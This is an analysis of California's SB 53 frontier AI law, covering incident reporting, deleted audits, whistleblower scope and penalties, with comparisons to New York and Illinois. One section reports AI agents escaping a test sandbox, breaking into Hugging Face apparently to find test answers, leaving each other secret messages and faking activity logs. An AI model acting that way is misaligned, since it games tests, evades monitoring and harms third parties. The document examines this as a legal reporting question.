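| Subject | Catastrophic risk and dangerous capabilities from internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Who can read it | Anyone | OES staff with a specific need to know |
| How often | On a schedule the company sets in its protocol | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company gives OES in writing |

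The final text is firmer in setting a default reporting schedule of three months. The July text required the company to state its schedule in days but set no maximum. Under the final text, a company can still choose its own schedule, but it has to be "reasonable."

There are reasonable arguments for confidentiality. Competitors might learn from an assessment of an unreleased model what a company was working on, or attackers might learn which model was worth stealing. A company might also write more frankly for a few officials than for the public. The July text let companies redact such material, but the public might not have learned much from a heavily redacted document.

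It is less clear what OES can do with the summaries. The act lets it send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. OES's yearly report also covers only incidents. Lawmakers could therefore be deciding whether to tighten SB 53 without seeing what companies have told the state about their most advanced models. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models may matter most for national security. They argue that if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, the reporting burdens everyone and brings them little of the benefit.

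They also warn that if a law requires a company to share its risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large frontier developer to publish its approach to assessing internal-use risks and to comply with its framework. But the company writes the framework, and it must send a summary of an assessment only if it has done one.

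### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major test of the incident rules came in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no access to the open internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

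Going by the public accounts, the two lists would have treated the event differently.

| Kind of incident | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | No public sign of it | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophe | No | No |
| Loss of control | Probably, if Hugging Face's property was damaged | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception | Probably | Arguable |
| Threshold reached for the first time | Possibly, for the unreleased model | Not on the list |

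Under the final text, whether this item applies depends on deception. Arnold and Llerena considered it soon after the event and doubted that it applied. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. More evidence appeared in late August. According to Mission Local, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear way of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

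The event happened during a test, but the law's exclusion for tests applies only to the item on deception, and only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena thought the agents' behavior arguably fell outside the exclusion.

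They saw the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to meet. The financial harm was limited and nobody was injured, so the event fell far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents seem to have done both. The condition concerns the risk an event demonstrates, so the small amount of damage should not determine whether it was met. A developer could have decided in good faith either to report the event or that it did not have to.

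State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was speaking at the California Assembly hearing *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which also had OpenAI and Anthropic on its agenda. The outside investigators had not yet published their findings about the faked logs. OES later defended the law's limits in a statement to Mission Local, and it does not seem to have publicly reconsidered.

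The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, and any report would have been confidential. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which might or might not include OES. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company announced it.

If the incident was reportable, the deadline could also be disputed. The report was due by 5 August if the 15 days are counted from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. But the 15 days run from when a developer discovers an incident, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company investigated the problem, so their findings could not settle when OpenAI knew enough for the 15 days to begin.

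OES might also have learned about the break-in another way. If OpenAI assessed whether its internal use of these models posed a catastrophic risk, it had to send OES a summary of the assessment, even though the break-in itself was not reportable. But that summary could have arrived up to three months later, or later still if OpenAI had chosen a longer schedule, and the act does not require the summary to describe particular incidents.

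The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days, and that none of these events triggered California's law. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only who and what the law applies to, not the list of incidents. OES cannot add to that list by regulation, so the Legislature would have to pass another bill. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards."

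### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature had taken a middle approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, that version covered events such as the theft or escape of a model, loss of control, and a model acting without a user's request. Developers had to report an event if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." This didn't require anyone to have been hurt, but an engineer opening the wrong file would probably not have been reportable. Developers had 72 hours to report, compared with SB 53's usual 15 days.

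California's final text has a similar test of increased risk but applies it only to deception by a model. Lawmakers could have narrowed the overly broad July text by applying the same test to stolen weights and escaped models, without requiring an injury before developers must report.

New York has since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. According to Arnold and Llerena, by July 2026 SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all defined the term identically. Their deadlines can still differ, but developers in New York and Illinois will have the same reasons as those in California for not reporting a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

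The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The version passed in June 2025 would have fitted that event better, because it covered a model that escaped or acted without a user's request, whether or not it deceived anyone. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not show an increased risk of critical harm. Under the current definition, the company could also have disputed whether its agents deceived it and whether the test was designed to make them do so.

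## What happened to the independent audits?

Before the final votes, lawmakers deleted the July text's requirement for yearly independent audits of whether large developers had followed their own safety plans. The only official explanation is that the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns. The deletion has not yet prevented any audits, because the first was not due until 2030, but the final text includes no other regular outside check on large developers. Illinois has since passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028. California has instead opted for a commission to write standards for AI auditors and a registry of those auditors.

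### What an auditor would have done

The amendments that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July set out the process:

1. From 1 January 2030, and at least once a year after that, a large developer hires an independent auditor. The auditor must employ or contract at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the safety of foundation models.
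2. The developer gives the auditor everything it has produced to comply with the act, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs.
3. The auditor writes a report on two questions. Did the developer substantially comply with its protocol over the past year? And was any part of the protocol too unclear to tell?
4. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor sends the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presents the outcome. The developer keeps the full report for five years.

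The Attorney General could have shared the summaries with the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the summaries would have been exempt from the state's public records law. The public would have seen only anonymized, combined information in the Attorney General's yearly report. If there had been six large developers, the report might have shown that two had departed from their protocols without naming them.

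An auditor who broke the rules, for example by knowingly leaving a material fact out of the report, faced a fine of up to $10,000. The fine was a weak deterrent, since a large developer chose its own auditor and might pay it far more than that every year. The clause required auditors to be independent but did not define independence, and no agency had to license them or set standards for their work. Under SB 1047, the Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards.

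The audit would have tested whether a developer followed its protocol, not whether the protocol was any good. Suppose Company C, the developer in the earlier comparison with $2 billion in revenue, promised to spend one afternoon testing each new model for biological risks. If it did so every time, the auditor would have had to report that it had kept its promise. The committee's staff hoped that auditors would also learn to judge whether companies were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but the clause did not require this.

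### Did the arguments fit the clause?

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based their case for audits on the Working Group report and the principle of "trust but verify." The Working Group had argued that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. It said outsiders could help because they are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer. It compared AI with the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm, and suggested that independent evidence might have led policymakers to act more thoughtfully.

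These are mainly arguments for letting outsiders examine the models. Under the July text, an auditor would instead have checked a company's records to see whether it had followed its plan. A small team with the right access could do that, so having thousands of outsiders would not have helped much. The argument about independence applies better, but not fully, because the developer would have hired and paid the auditor.

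The Working Group also thought that public disclosure and outside verification could start a "race to the top," because companies that cut corners would attract attention. The clause would have done little to start one, since an anonymized report would not have shown the public which companies were following their plans. Its main benefit would have been to inform the Attorney General.

Commenters on the Working Group's draft had raised several problems, including evaluators' trouble getting access to models. The audit clause partly solved that one by giving auditors a right to the material they needed. The field's lack of settled standards is a bigger problem for testing whether a model is dangerous than for checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised. But the lack of standards would still have mattered for these audits, because two auditors could have disagreed about what counted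 as substantial compliance.

Besides the delay until 2030, the staff's answer to the shortage of auditors was that government can help a useful market grow when it would not grow on its own. This argument has some merit, because few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to buy an audit. The bill would also have needed only a few auditors at first, since it covered only a few companies.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter about AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on AI auditors. They wanted auditors to have certified credentials, a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and legal consequences for misconduct. SB 53's audit clause provided only the legal consequences, through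 the $10,000 fine. Critics could therefore object that it required audits without establishing who was qualified to do them. Lawmakers could have met that objection by adding rules for auditors before 2030, but they deleted the clause.

### Why did lawmakers remove it?

The Appropriations Committee's amendments of 29 August probably removed the independent audits. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article on the AI news site Transformer that was online by 5 September 2025, reported that the audits had been removed the week before. That timing would weaken the case that the deletion came from the governor's office, because Wiener mentioned the administration when describing the later floor amendments.

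In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not identify who had objected to the audits, and the industry letters they excerpted do not show this either. The July letters predate the audit clause, and by September the clause had been removed. The letter on AB 1405 suggests what the trade groups might have told Wiener, but it was about another bill.

Other California bills also lost their audit requirements. Earlier versions of SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on bias in health care AI, had required independent audits. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that, despite numerous attempts, the state had not yet enacted any such requirement for AI systems. The bills dealt with very different products, which suggests that SB 53's audits met a general resistance to AI auditing requirements and that the details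 of the clause may not have mattered much.

The committee's staff had strongly supported the audits, writing in July that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification." The deletion again left SB 53 without the audits that New York's RAISE Act required, but the staff did not mention them when comparing the two bills in their September analysis. Elsewhere in the analysis, they acknowledged that the deleted clause had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

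### What an audit could have found

The final text requires large frontier developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but not to hire any. A company could write that it brings in outside evaluators when its staff think they would be useful, and then never bring any in because its staff don't think so.

To see what this leaves out, suppose Company C promises in its framework that its security team will review every week who has had access to the weights of its unreleased models. After a reorganization, the reviews stop for four months. Nobody steals anything, and C's managers do not notice that the reviews have stopped.

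C's published documents would not reveal the lapse. Its framework would still describe weekly reviews, and a transparency report summarizes the assessments and other steps that the company believes were taken for a particular model. OES would not learn of the lapse either, because nothing reportable has happened.

An employee might report it, but would have to notice that the reviews had stopped, realize that this broke the law, and be willing to accuse their employer. After a reorganization, each member of the team might assume that someone else had taken over the reviews. The Attorney General could sue C for failing to follow its framework, but would first have to find out, and the act does not provide for routine inspections.

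An auditor would have asked for the year's review records and found that four months were missing, without needing a tip or a reason to suspect C. C would also have known that someone was going to check. Such audits are probably the most important thing the final text lost. They find unintended failures that nobody is hiding, as well as some failures that people are hiding.

Audits have limits too. A yearly audit might not have found the gap until months after it opened, and the auditor would have had to decide whether it was "substantial." A determined company could have withheld records. And an audit would not have helped if the framework had never promised to review access.

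Transformer argued that without audits the bill relied more on trust than on verification, and that catching violations would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. This is close to right, though outsiders can spot some violations, such as a new model released without a transparency report. The article also pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. That gives companies another reason to write careful policies, but lawsuits over reasonable care usually come after someone has been harmed.

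The auditor's second question, about clarity, might have become more valuable after the September amendments, which let companies describe their plans in more general terms. If C promised only "appropriate" security reviews, an auditor could have reported to the Attorney General that nobody could tell whether C was keeping its promise. Under the final text, no one outside C has to agree that its framework is clear enough to check.

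### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that address what the trade groups had said was missing, a system for deciding who can audit AI and how. Bauer-Kahan planned to turn her bill, AB 1405, into a registry of independent AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney made his bill, SB 813, take effect only if AB 1405 became law.

As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it on 1 July 2026, SB 813 would establish a seven-member commission by 1 July 2027, unless another pending bill created a commission that could take over the work. The members would include an academic who studies AI safety, an accountant, two people from businesses that develop or use AI, and the Attorney General or a designee. They would write two kinds of standards:

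- **Minimum compliance standards** would help auditors check whether an AI system meets the requirements of state law. The commission would have to give priority to systems that state law already covers, so it could write a standard for checking compliance with SB 53.
- **Advanced safety standards** would be for systems that substantially exceed those requirements. They would cover whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether the remaining risk is appropriate, which SB 53's auditors would not have had to consider.

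The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest.

That version of SB 813 did not require any company to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of the standards would not by itself make a company liable. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit under the standards would be relevant evidence but would not decide the case. A careful company might want an audit for that reason, but a company with something to hide could decline one.

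SB 813 and AB 1405 therefore do not restore the duty to hire an auditor, which SB 53 lost, although they could make it easier to restore. SB 1047 had combined that duty with a public body to set standards. The July text of SB 53 kept the duty but not the standards, which SB 813 provides.

Industry was less receptive to the new system than the AB 1405 letter might suggest. TechNet opposed SB 813 because it expected different states to set conflicting standards. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. It doubted that seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for everything from health care to critical infrastructure, and pointed to established standards organizations that convene thousands of experts. Both groups may still have wanted standards for auditors, but their objections suggest that California's lack of them was not their only concern.

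### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's law, SB 315, is much closer to the deleted clause. It largely copies SB 53 but also requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028. The table compares the July text with SB 315 as the Illinois legislature passed it, based on the summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | SB 53, July text | Illinois's SB 315 |
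|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2030 | 2028 |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether the company followed its protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell | Whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its framework, and its internal controls |
| Standards for the audit | None specified | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
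| Disclosure of the auditor's conflicts of interest | Not required | Required |
| What state officials can see | A summary | The audit report |
| What the public can see | Anonymized, combined information | A summary for each company |

SB 315 restores most of what SB 53 lost and is stronger in several ways. The public summaries matter most because they will show customers and competitors which companies kept their promises. The higher revenue threshold makes little difference, since companies below $500 million no longer have to write a framework in California either.

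Illinois audits could also help California. The two laws require similar frameworks from similar companies, so a company may well publish one framework for both states. If an Illinois auditor found that the company had not followed its framework, the published summary could give California's Attorney General grounds to investigate under SB 53. But the summary might leave out the details, and Illinois officials, not California's, have access to the full report.

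The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the field has few, so auditors there may still face the problem that worried critics in California. California's commission could supply some standards, but if it starts work in mid-2027, it will have little time before the Illinois requirement begins.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that the law would probably require outside testing eventually, but that it was not yet clear what form the testing should take. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and government to block those that failed. The company also proposed that independent evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports and say whether they disagreed with the conclusions.

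That would address whether a company's precautions are good enough, a question SB 53's auditors could have ignored. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month would address it too. The bill would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors twice a year to check both their compliance and the adequacy of their safety frameworks. SB 315's audits, like those in the July text, mainly check compliance, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

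## Which workers kept whistleblower protection?

Without audits, California depends heavily on insiders to learn that a developer has broken its promises. The July text of SB 53 protected nearly everyone on a large developer's staff, as well as outsiders who worked on catastrophic risk. After the September amendments, the bill covers only employees whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. General California law still protects other employees who report a violation, but probably not contractors.

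### Who counts as a whistleblower

The July text defined an employee as "a person who performs services for an employer." According to the amendments printed by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the definition included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members involved with "assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk." It also included corporate officers, whatever they worked on.

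The enacted text drops that definition. It protects a "covered employee," meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

| Person | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher on the staff | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer who guards model weights | Yes | Probably |
| Salesperson or other employee without safety duties | Yes, on a plain reading | No |
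| Freelancer who tests for catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Unpaid adviser on catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Corporate officer | Yes | Only an employee with the right duties |

The amendments therefore removed protection from two groups, but in their September analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only the removal of contractors. They explained that outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors would have no protection. They did not list the loss of protection among a company's own employees, although their summary of the bill quotes the new definition. They also kept an old sentence that likened SB 53 to New York's RAISE Act for protecting "employees and contractors."

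Before the September amendments, the bill's wording seems to have protected employees without safety duties. The word "including" normally introduces examples of a general category, and a salesperson fits the category here because they perform services for an employer. In July, however, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies described the bill as protecting only corporate officers and people involved in risk work. On that reading, employees without safety duties had no protection to lose.

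San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The July text probably did not protect all those contractors. It named only those who worked on catastrophic risk, a limit that would have been pointless if the general definition already covered every contractor. The contractors who lost protection were a smaller group, but they were the most likely to notice a dangerous model.

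Even for employees who work on safety, the new definition leaves some doubt about who is covered. A junior engineer who runs tests that another team designed is clearly involved in assessing risk, but her employer could argue that only her manager is responsible for it. The act requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each employee every year. A company that chooses to write must first decide who is covered, and an engineer who gets no letter may assume that she has no protection, even if a court would disagree.

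Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the definition as "quite narrow" and describes the incidents it covers as a high bar. The second criticism is weaker, because an employee's job only has to concern the risk of an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. The security engineer in the table probably qualifies because the whistleblower chapter's separate list of incidents still includes model-weight thefts that cause only property damage.

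### What they can report, and to whom

Both texts protect an employee who reasonably believes the developer has violated the act. They also protect reports of some dangers that break no law, as the Working Group had suggested. The group's example was a company that released a model without following its own safety policy, which might not be illegal.

The amendments narrowed the protection for reporting dangers. The July text protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk." The final text requires reasonable cause to believe that such a risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

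The final text makes it harder to report a danger that is still unclear. Suppose a researcher thinks her company's biological tests are too shallow to show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Under the July text, she could have argued that releasing the model posed a foreseeable and material risk, but under the final text, the company could reply that a gap in its testing is not a specific danger.

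The new wording may also exclude purely financial disasters. If a model could steal $2 billion from a bank in one unsupervised attack, the risk would be catastrophic under both texts, but the theft would be hard to describe as a danger to public health or safety. Lawmakers may not have intended this, because the whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk still includes $1 billion in property damage. A court could interpret "safety" broadly for that reason, but an employee who reported such a risk could not be sure of protection.

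Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Both texts protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. In the final text, that colleague must also be a covered employee. A researcher who takes her concern to a company lawyer might lose SB 53's protection because the lawyer's job does not involve critical safety incidents.

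OES is not on the list of protected recipients, even though the amendments made it the office that receives incident reports. A covered employee who wanted to report a concealed incident would be safer calling the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which keeps callers' identities confidential during its initial review. Journalists are not on the list in either version of the bill, so Tech Policy Press overstates the law's protection when it describes it as covering employees who "warn the public."

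### The clause on outside testing firms

The July text had a separate clause for organizations that supplied goods or services related to managing catastrophic risk, such as testing laboratories. It would have barred a large developer from using a contract or policy to stop these organizations, or their employees, from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause did not ban retaliation, so a developer could still have stopped hiring a laboratory that made such a report.

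The final text has no such clause. Staff did not list its deletion separately, though they may have considered it part of removing contractors.

In the earlier example, Company C's contract with an outside laboratory let C block publication of the findings. The July text would have barred C from using such a contract to keep the laboratory from going to the Attorney General, but the final text does not.

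### What survived or grew

Employees who still qualify kept most of the practical protections:

- A large frontier developer must let covered employees report problems internally without giving their names. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, but the company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses.
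- An employee who sues must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in, for example, her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.
- If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her attorney's fees.
- She can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

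In April 2025, three months before Wiener added the safety plans, the bill already required an internal channel for anonymous reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff. The July text would have opened that channel to everyone it defined as an employee, including contractors who worked on catastrophic risk.

Tech Policy Press objects that the law lacks a proper deadline for bringing claims and a full set of remedies. The July text had the same gaps, so the September amendments did not create them.

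The amendments widened the protections in one respect, by applying them at every frontier developer regardless of revenue. Safety staff at Company A, the developer with $60 million in revenue, therefore gained protection but not an anonymous reporting channel.

The final text also prohibits the Attorney General's yearly report on whistleblowers from compromising a covered employee's confidentiality. The July text required the report to be anonymized but lacked this prohibition.

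### Three workers at Company C

Employees whom SB 53 leaves out can still use Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. According to the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an employer may not stop employees from telling certain entities about something they reasonably believe is a violation of law, or retaliate against them for doing so. Both texts preserve this law, and the final text adds that employees who are not covered employees can use it to report violations of SB 53.

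Suppose Company C hires a freelance red-teamer. She finds that a model gives expert help with making nerve agents, and C decides to release it without fixing the problem. Under the July text, she would have counted as an employee, so she could have gone to the Attorney General, and C could not have used her contract to silence her or ended the contract in retaliation. The final text does not protect her. Section 1102.5 probably does not either, because the staff's summary describes it as a law for employees and releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

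If she were instead an employee of a testing firm, Section 1102.5 might stop the firm from punishing her for reporting a violation, but it would not stop C from dropping the firm.

Suppose a salesperson learns that one of C's models escaped the company's control and caused an accident that injured a hospital patient. More than 15 days later, she discovers that C knew about the incident and never reported it. On a plain reading, the July text would have protected her if she told the Attorney General. She is not a covered employee under the final text, so C does not have to let her use its anonymous channel. But C broke the law by failing to report the incident, and section 1102.5 protects her if she reports that violation.

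Her position would be much worse if C had concealed the theft of a model's weights and nobody had been hurt. The July text required C to report the theft, so she could have reported C's silence as a violation. The final text does not require C to report it, so section 1102.5 would not apply unless C broke some other law. Only covered employees can use SB 53 to report a danger that is not illegal.

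The third worker, a safety researcher on C's staff, runs the same test as the red-teamer and gets the same result. Both texts protect her if she tells the Attorney General, even if C has broken no law, because she has good evidence of a specific and substantial danger. The final text does not protect the red-teamer, who has the same evidence.

### Was existing law already enough?

In a September letter excerpted by the committee's staff, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry." They thought a special standard would cause confusion. They argued that existing laws draw a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers may reasonably disagree about which experiments are dangerous. They considered even the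 narrower phrase "specific and substantial danger" too subjective.

The groups were largely right about employees who report violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that because the act's requirements are legally binding, whistleblower protections apply to any employee who reports a company for breaking them. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own published safety plan might not have broken any law, so section 1102.5 might not have protected an employee who reported it.

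Existing whistleblower laws may not protect employees who report dangers that are still legal. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, but the framework does not have to be good. If a developer follows a weak framework and releases a dangerous model, an employee may have no violation to report. The Working Group had identified this gap, and the final text of SB 53 closes it only for covered employees.

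The argument also does not explain why contractors should lose protection, since section 1102.5 does not seem to cover them. One of the Public Press's sources said companies wanted less risk of bad publicity or exposed trade secrets, and the Public Press reports that the narrowing gave them that. The Chamber's coalition had raised concerns about trade secrets and reputation in July. It had also objected to calling contractors "employees," because this could later cause confusion about their legal status. But it suggested avoiding that problem by protecting a "covered person," defined to include both employees and contractors. Lawmakers changed the label to "covered employee" and left contractors out, which went further than the suggestion required.

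## How did the penalties change?

The July text set maximum penalties ranging from $10,000 for a minor violation to $10 million for a repeated, knowing and dangerous one. The final text has a single maximum of $1 million per violation. This lowered the maximum for repeated knowing and dangerous violations, left it unchanged for the first such violation, and raised it for everything else. The Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, but seems to have relied mainly on older laws.

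### From tiers to a single maximum

Wiener's 8 July version had an ordinary penalty and a higher one for "willful or reckless" violations, but left both amounts blank. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this was too vague. Their amendments made the penalty depend on whether the developer knew it was breaking the act, and on whether the violation created a material risk of death (even of one person), serious physical injury or catastrophe.

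The table compares those tiers with the enacted text.

| Violation | July maximum | Final maximum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | $1 million | 100 times higher |
| Knowing, no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 times higher |
| Unknowing, material risk | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 times higher |
| Knowing, material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million | None |
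| Knowing, material risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million | 10 times lower |

These are maximums. The final text makes the actual amount depend on "the severity of the violation" but gives no method for measuring severity. A court would probably treat a deliberate violation as worse than a careless one, but the Attorney General no longer has to prove that a company knew what it was doing, or that it put anyone in danger, to seek more than $10,000. Knowledge can be hard to prove in a large company, where employees may break a promise that someone else made.

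The final text also penalizes fewer kinds of violation. The July penalties applied to any violation of the act's chapter on AI developers. The final ones apply when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send in a required document, or produces one that does not comply
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

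As a result, at least one duty seems to have no penalty. A developer must keep the original versions of documents it redacts, but discarding an original is not on the list of violations that carry penalties.

### Three violations at Company C

Company C, the developer in the earlier examples with $2 billion in revenue, shows how the two systems differ in practice.

C releases a model and publishes its transparency report three weeks late because two departments each thought the other had done it. The July text put this violation in the lowest tier, and the committee's staff used late publication of a report as their example of that tier. C would have had 30 days to correct a first violation after the Attorney General notified it. Publishing the report counted as a correction even after the deadline, so C would have owed nothing. If it had made the same mistake again, it could have owed up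 to $10,000.

Under the final text, C could owe up to $1 million for a first violation and has no right to avoid the penalty by correcting the mistake. For a harmless delay, a court should set the amount far below the maximum. The Attorney General could send a warning instead of suing, but C cannot insist on one.

**A first grave violation.** In its framework, C promises not to release a model that can help people make biological weapons until certain safeguards are working. C's executives knowingly break this promise by releasing such a model before the safeguards are ready, which puts lives at risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million under both texts.

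If the executives had wrongly but honestly believed the safeguards were working, the maximum penalty would have been $100,000 under the July version of the bill but still $1 million under the final version.

A year later, C commits a second grave violation by doing the same thing with its next model. The July text allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for this violation, while the final text allows up to $1 million. In total, C could have owed $11 million under the July text, compared with $2 million under the final one. The gap would grow with each further violation.

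The final text therefore raises the maximum penalty for careless companies and lowers it for companies that repeatedly break the law on purpose, an odd combination for a law about catastrophes. Lawmakers could have kept the $10 million maximum for repeat violations while raising the lower maximums, and staff did not explain the choice of a single figure.

### What the reports got wrong

Wiener's draft of SB 53 had blanks instead of penalty amounts, and the July text that replaced it limited the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press nevertheless reported that California had cut the maximum fine for events that injure or kill 50 people from $10 million "in the original draft" to $1 million. The fines are also for breaking the act's rules on documents, statements, incident reports and frameworks, not for causing disasters. A company that followed all of these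 rules could contribute to a mass-casualty event and owe no penalty under SB 53. Breaking several rules could bring several penalties even if nobody was hurt.

The paper's calculation that the maximum penalty "pencils out to $20,000 per life" is misleading. The act does not limit existing rights or remedies, so victims and their families could still sue under other laws.

In September, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed a reduction from $10 million to $1 million among the ways the bill had been narrowed. That is accurate for the highest penalty in each version. Later in the analysis, they mentioned that the earlier version had several tiers, but not that the maximum had risen for three of them.

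In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error." This was slightly overstated, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount must reflect the violation's severity. But the complaint would have made little sense under the July text, which treated most paperwork errors mildly. The groups also repeated their request for a right to cure, a period of at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation without being penalized. The July text had allowed 30 days for a first minor violation, but the final text removed that period.

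### Who can be fined, and who can sue

Only large frontier developers can now be fined under the act. Company B, with $300 million in revenue, could have owed up to $10 million for a repeat violation under the July text, but it can no longer be fined. Company A, with $60 million in revenue, can't be fined either.

If A conceals an accident in which its model injured someone, the Attorney General might still try to use California's Unfair Competition Law against it. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other statutes. But this route is less certain than a fine under SB 53.

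Staff did not explain why smaller developers are exempt from penalties. The revenue test was meant to spare startups, and a $1 million fine would hurt a company with $60 million in revenue much more than one with $2 billion. But the size of a fine already depends on the severity of the violation, and lawmakers could have set a lower maximum for smaller companies. Small developers must still report incidents, though their compliance depends heavily on goodwill.

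The July and September texts both let only the Attorney General sue for the civil penalties. The July text also allowed small fines against auditors, but the September amendments removed these along with the audits.

### Can $1 million deter a large developer?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill covered only five companies, all in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It put their combined market value at nearly $5.7 trillion. Company C, which is much smaller than most of them, earns $1 million in a little over four hours.

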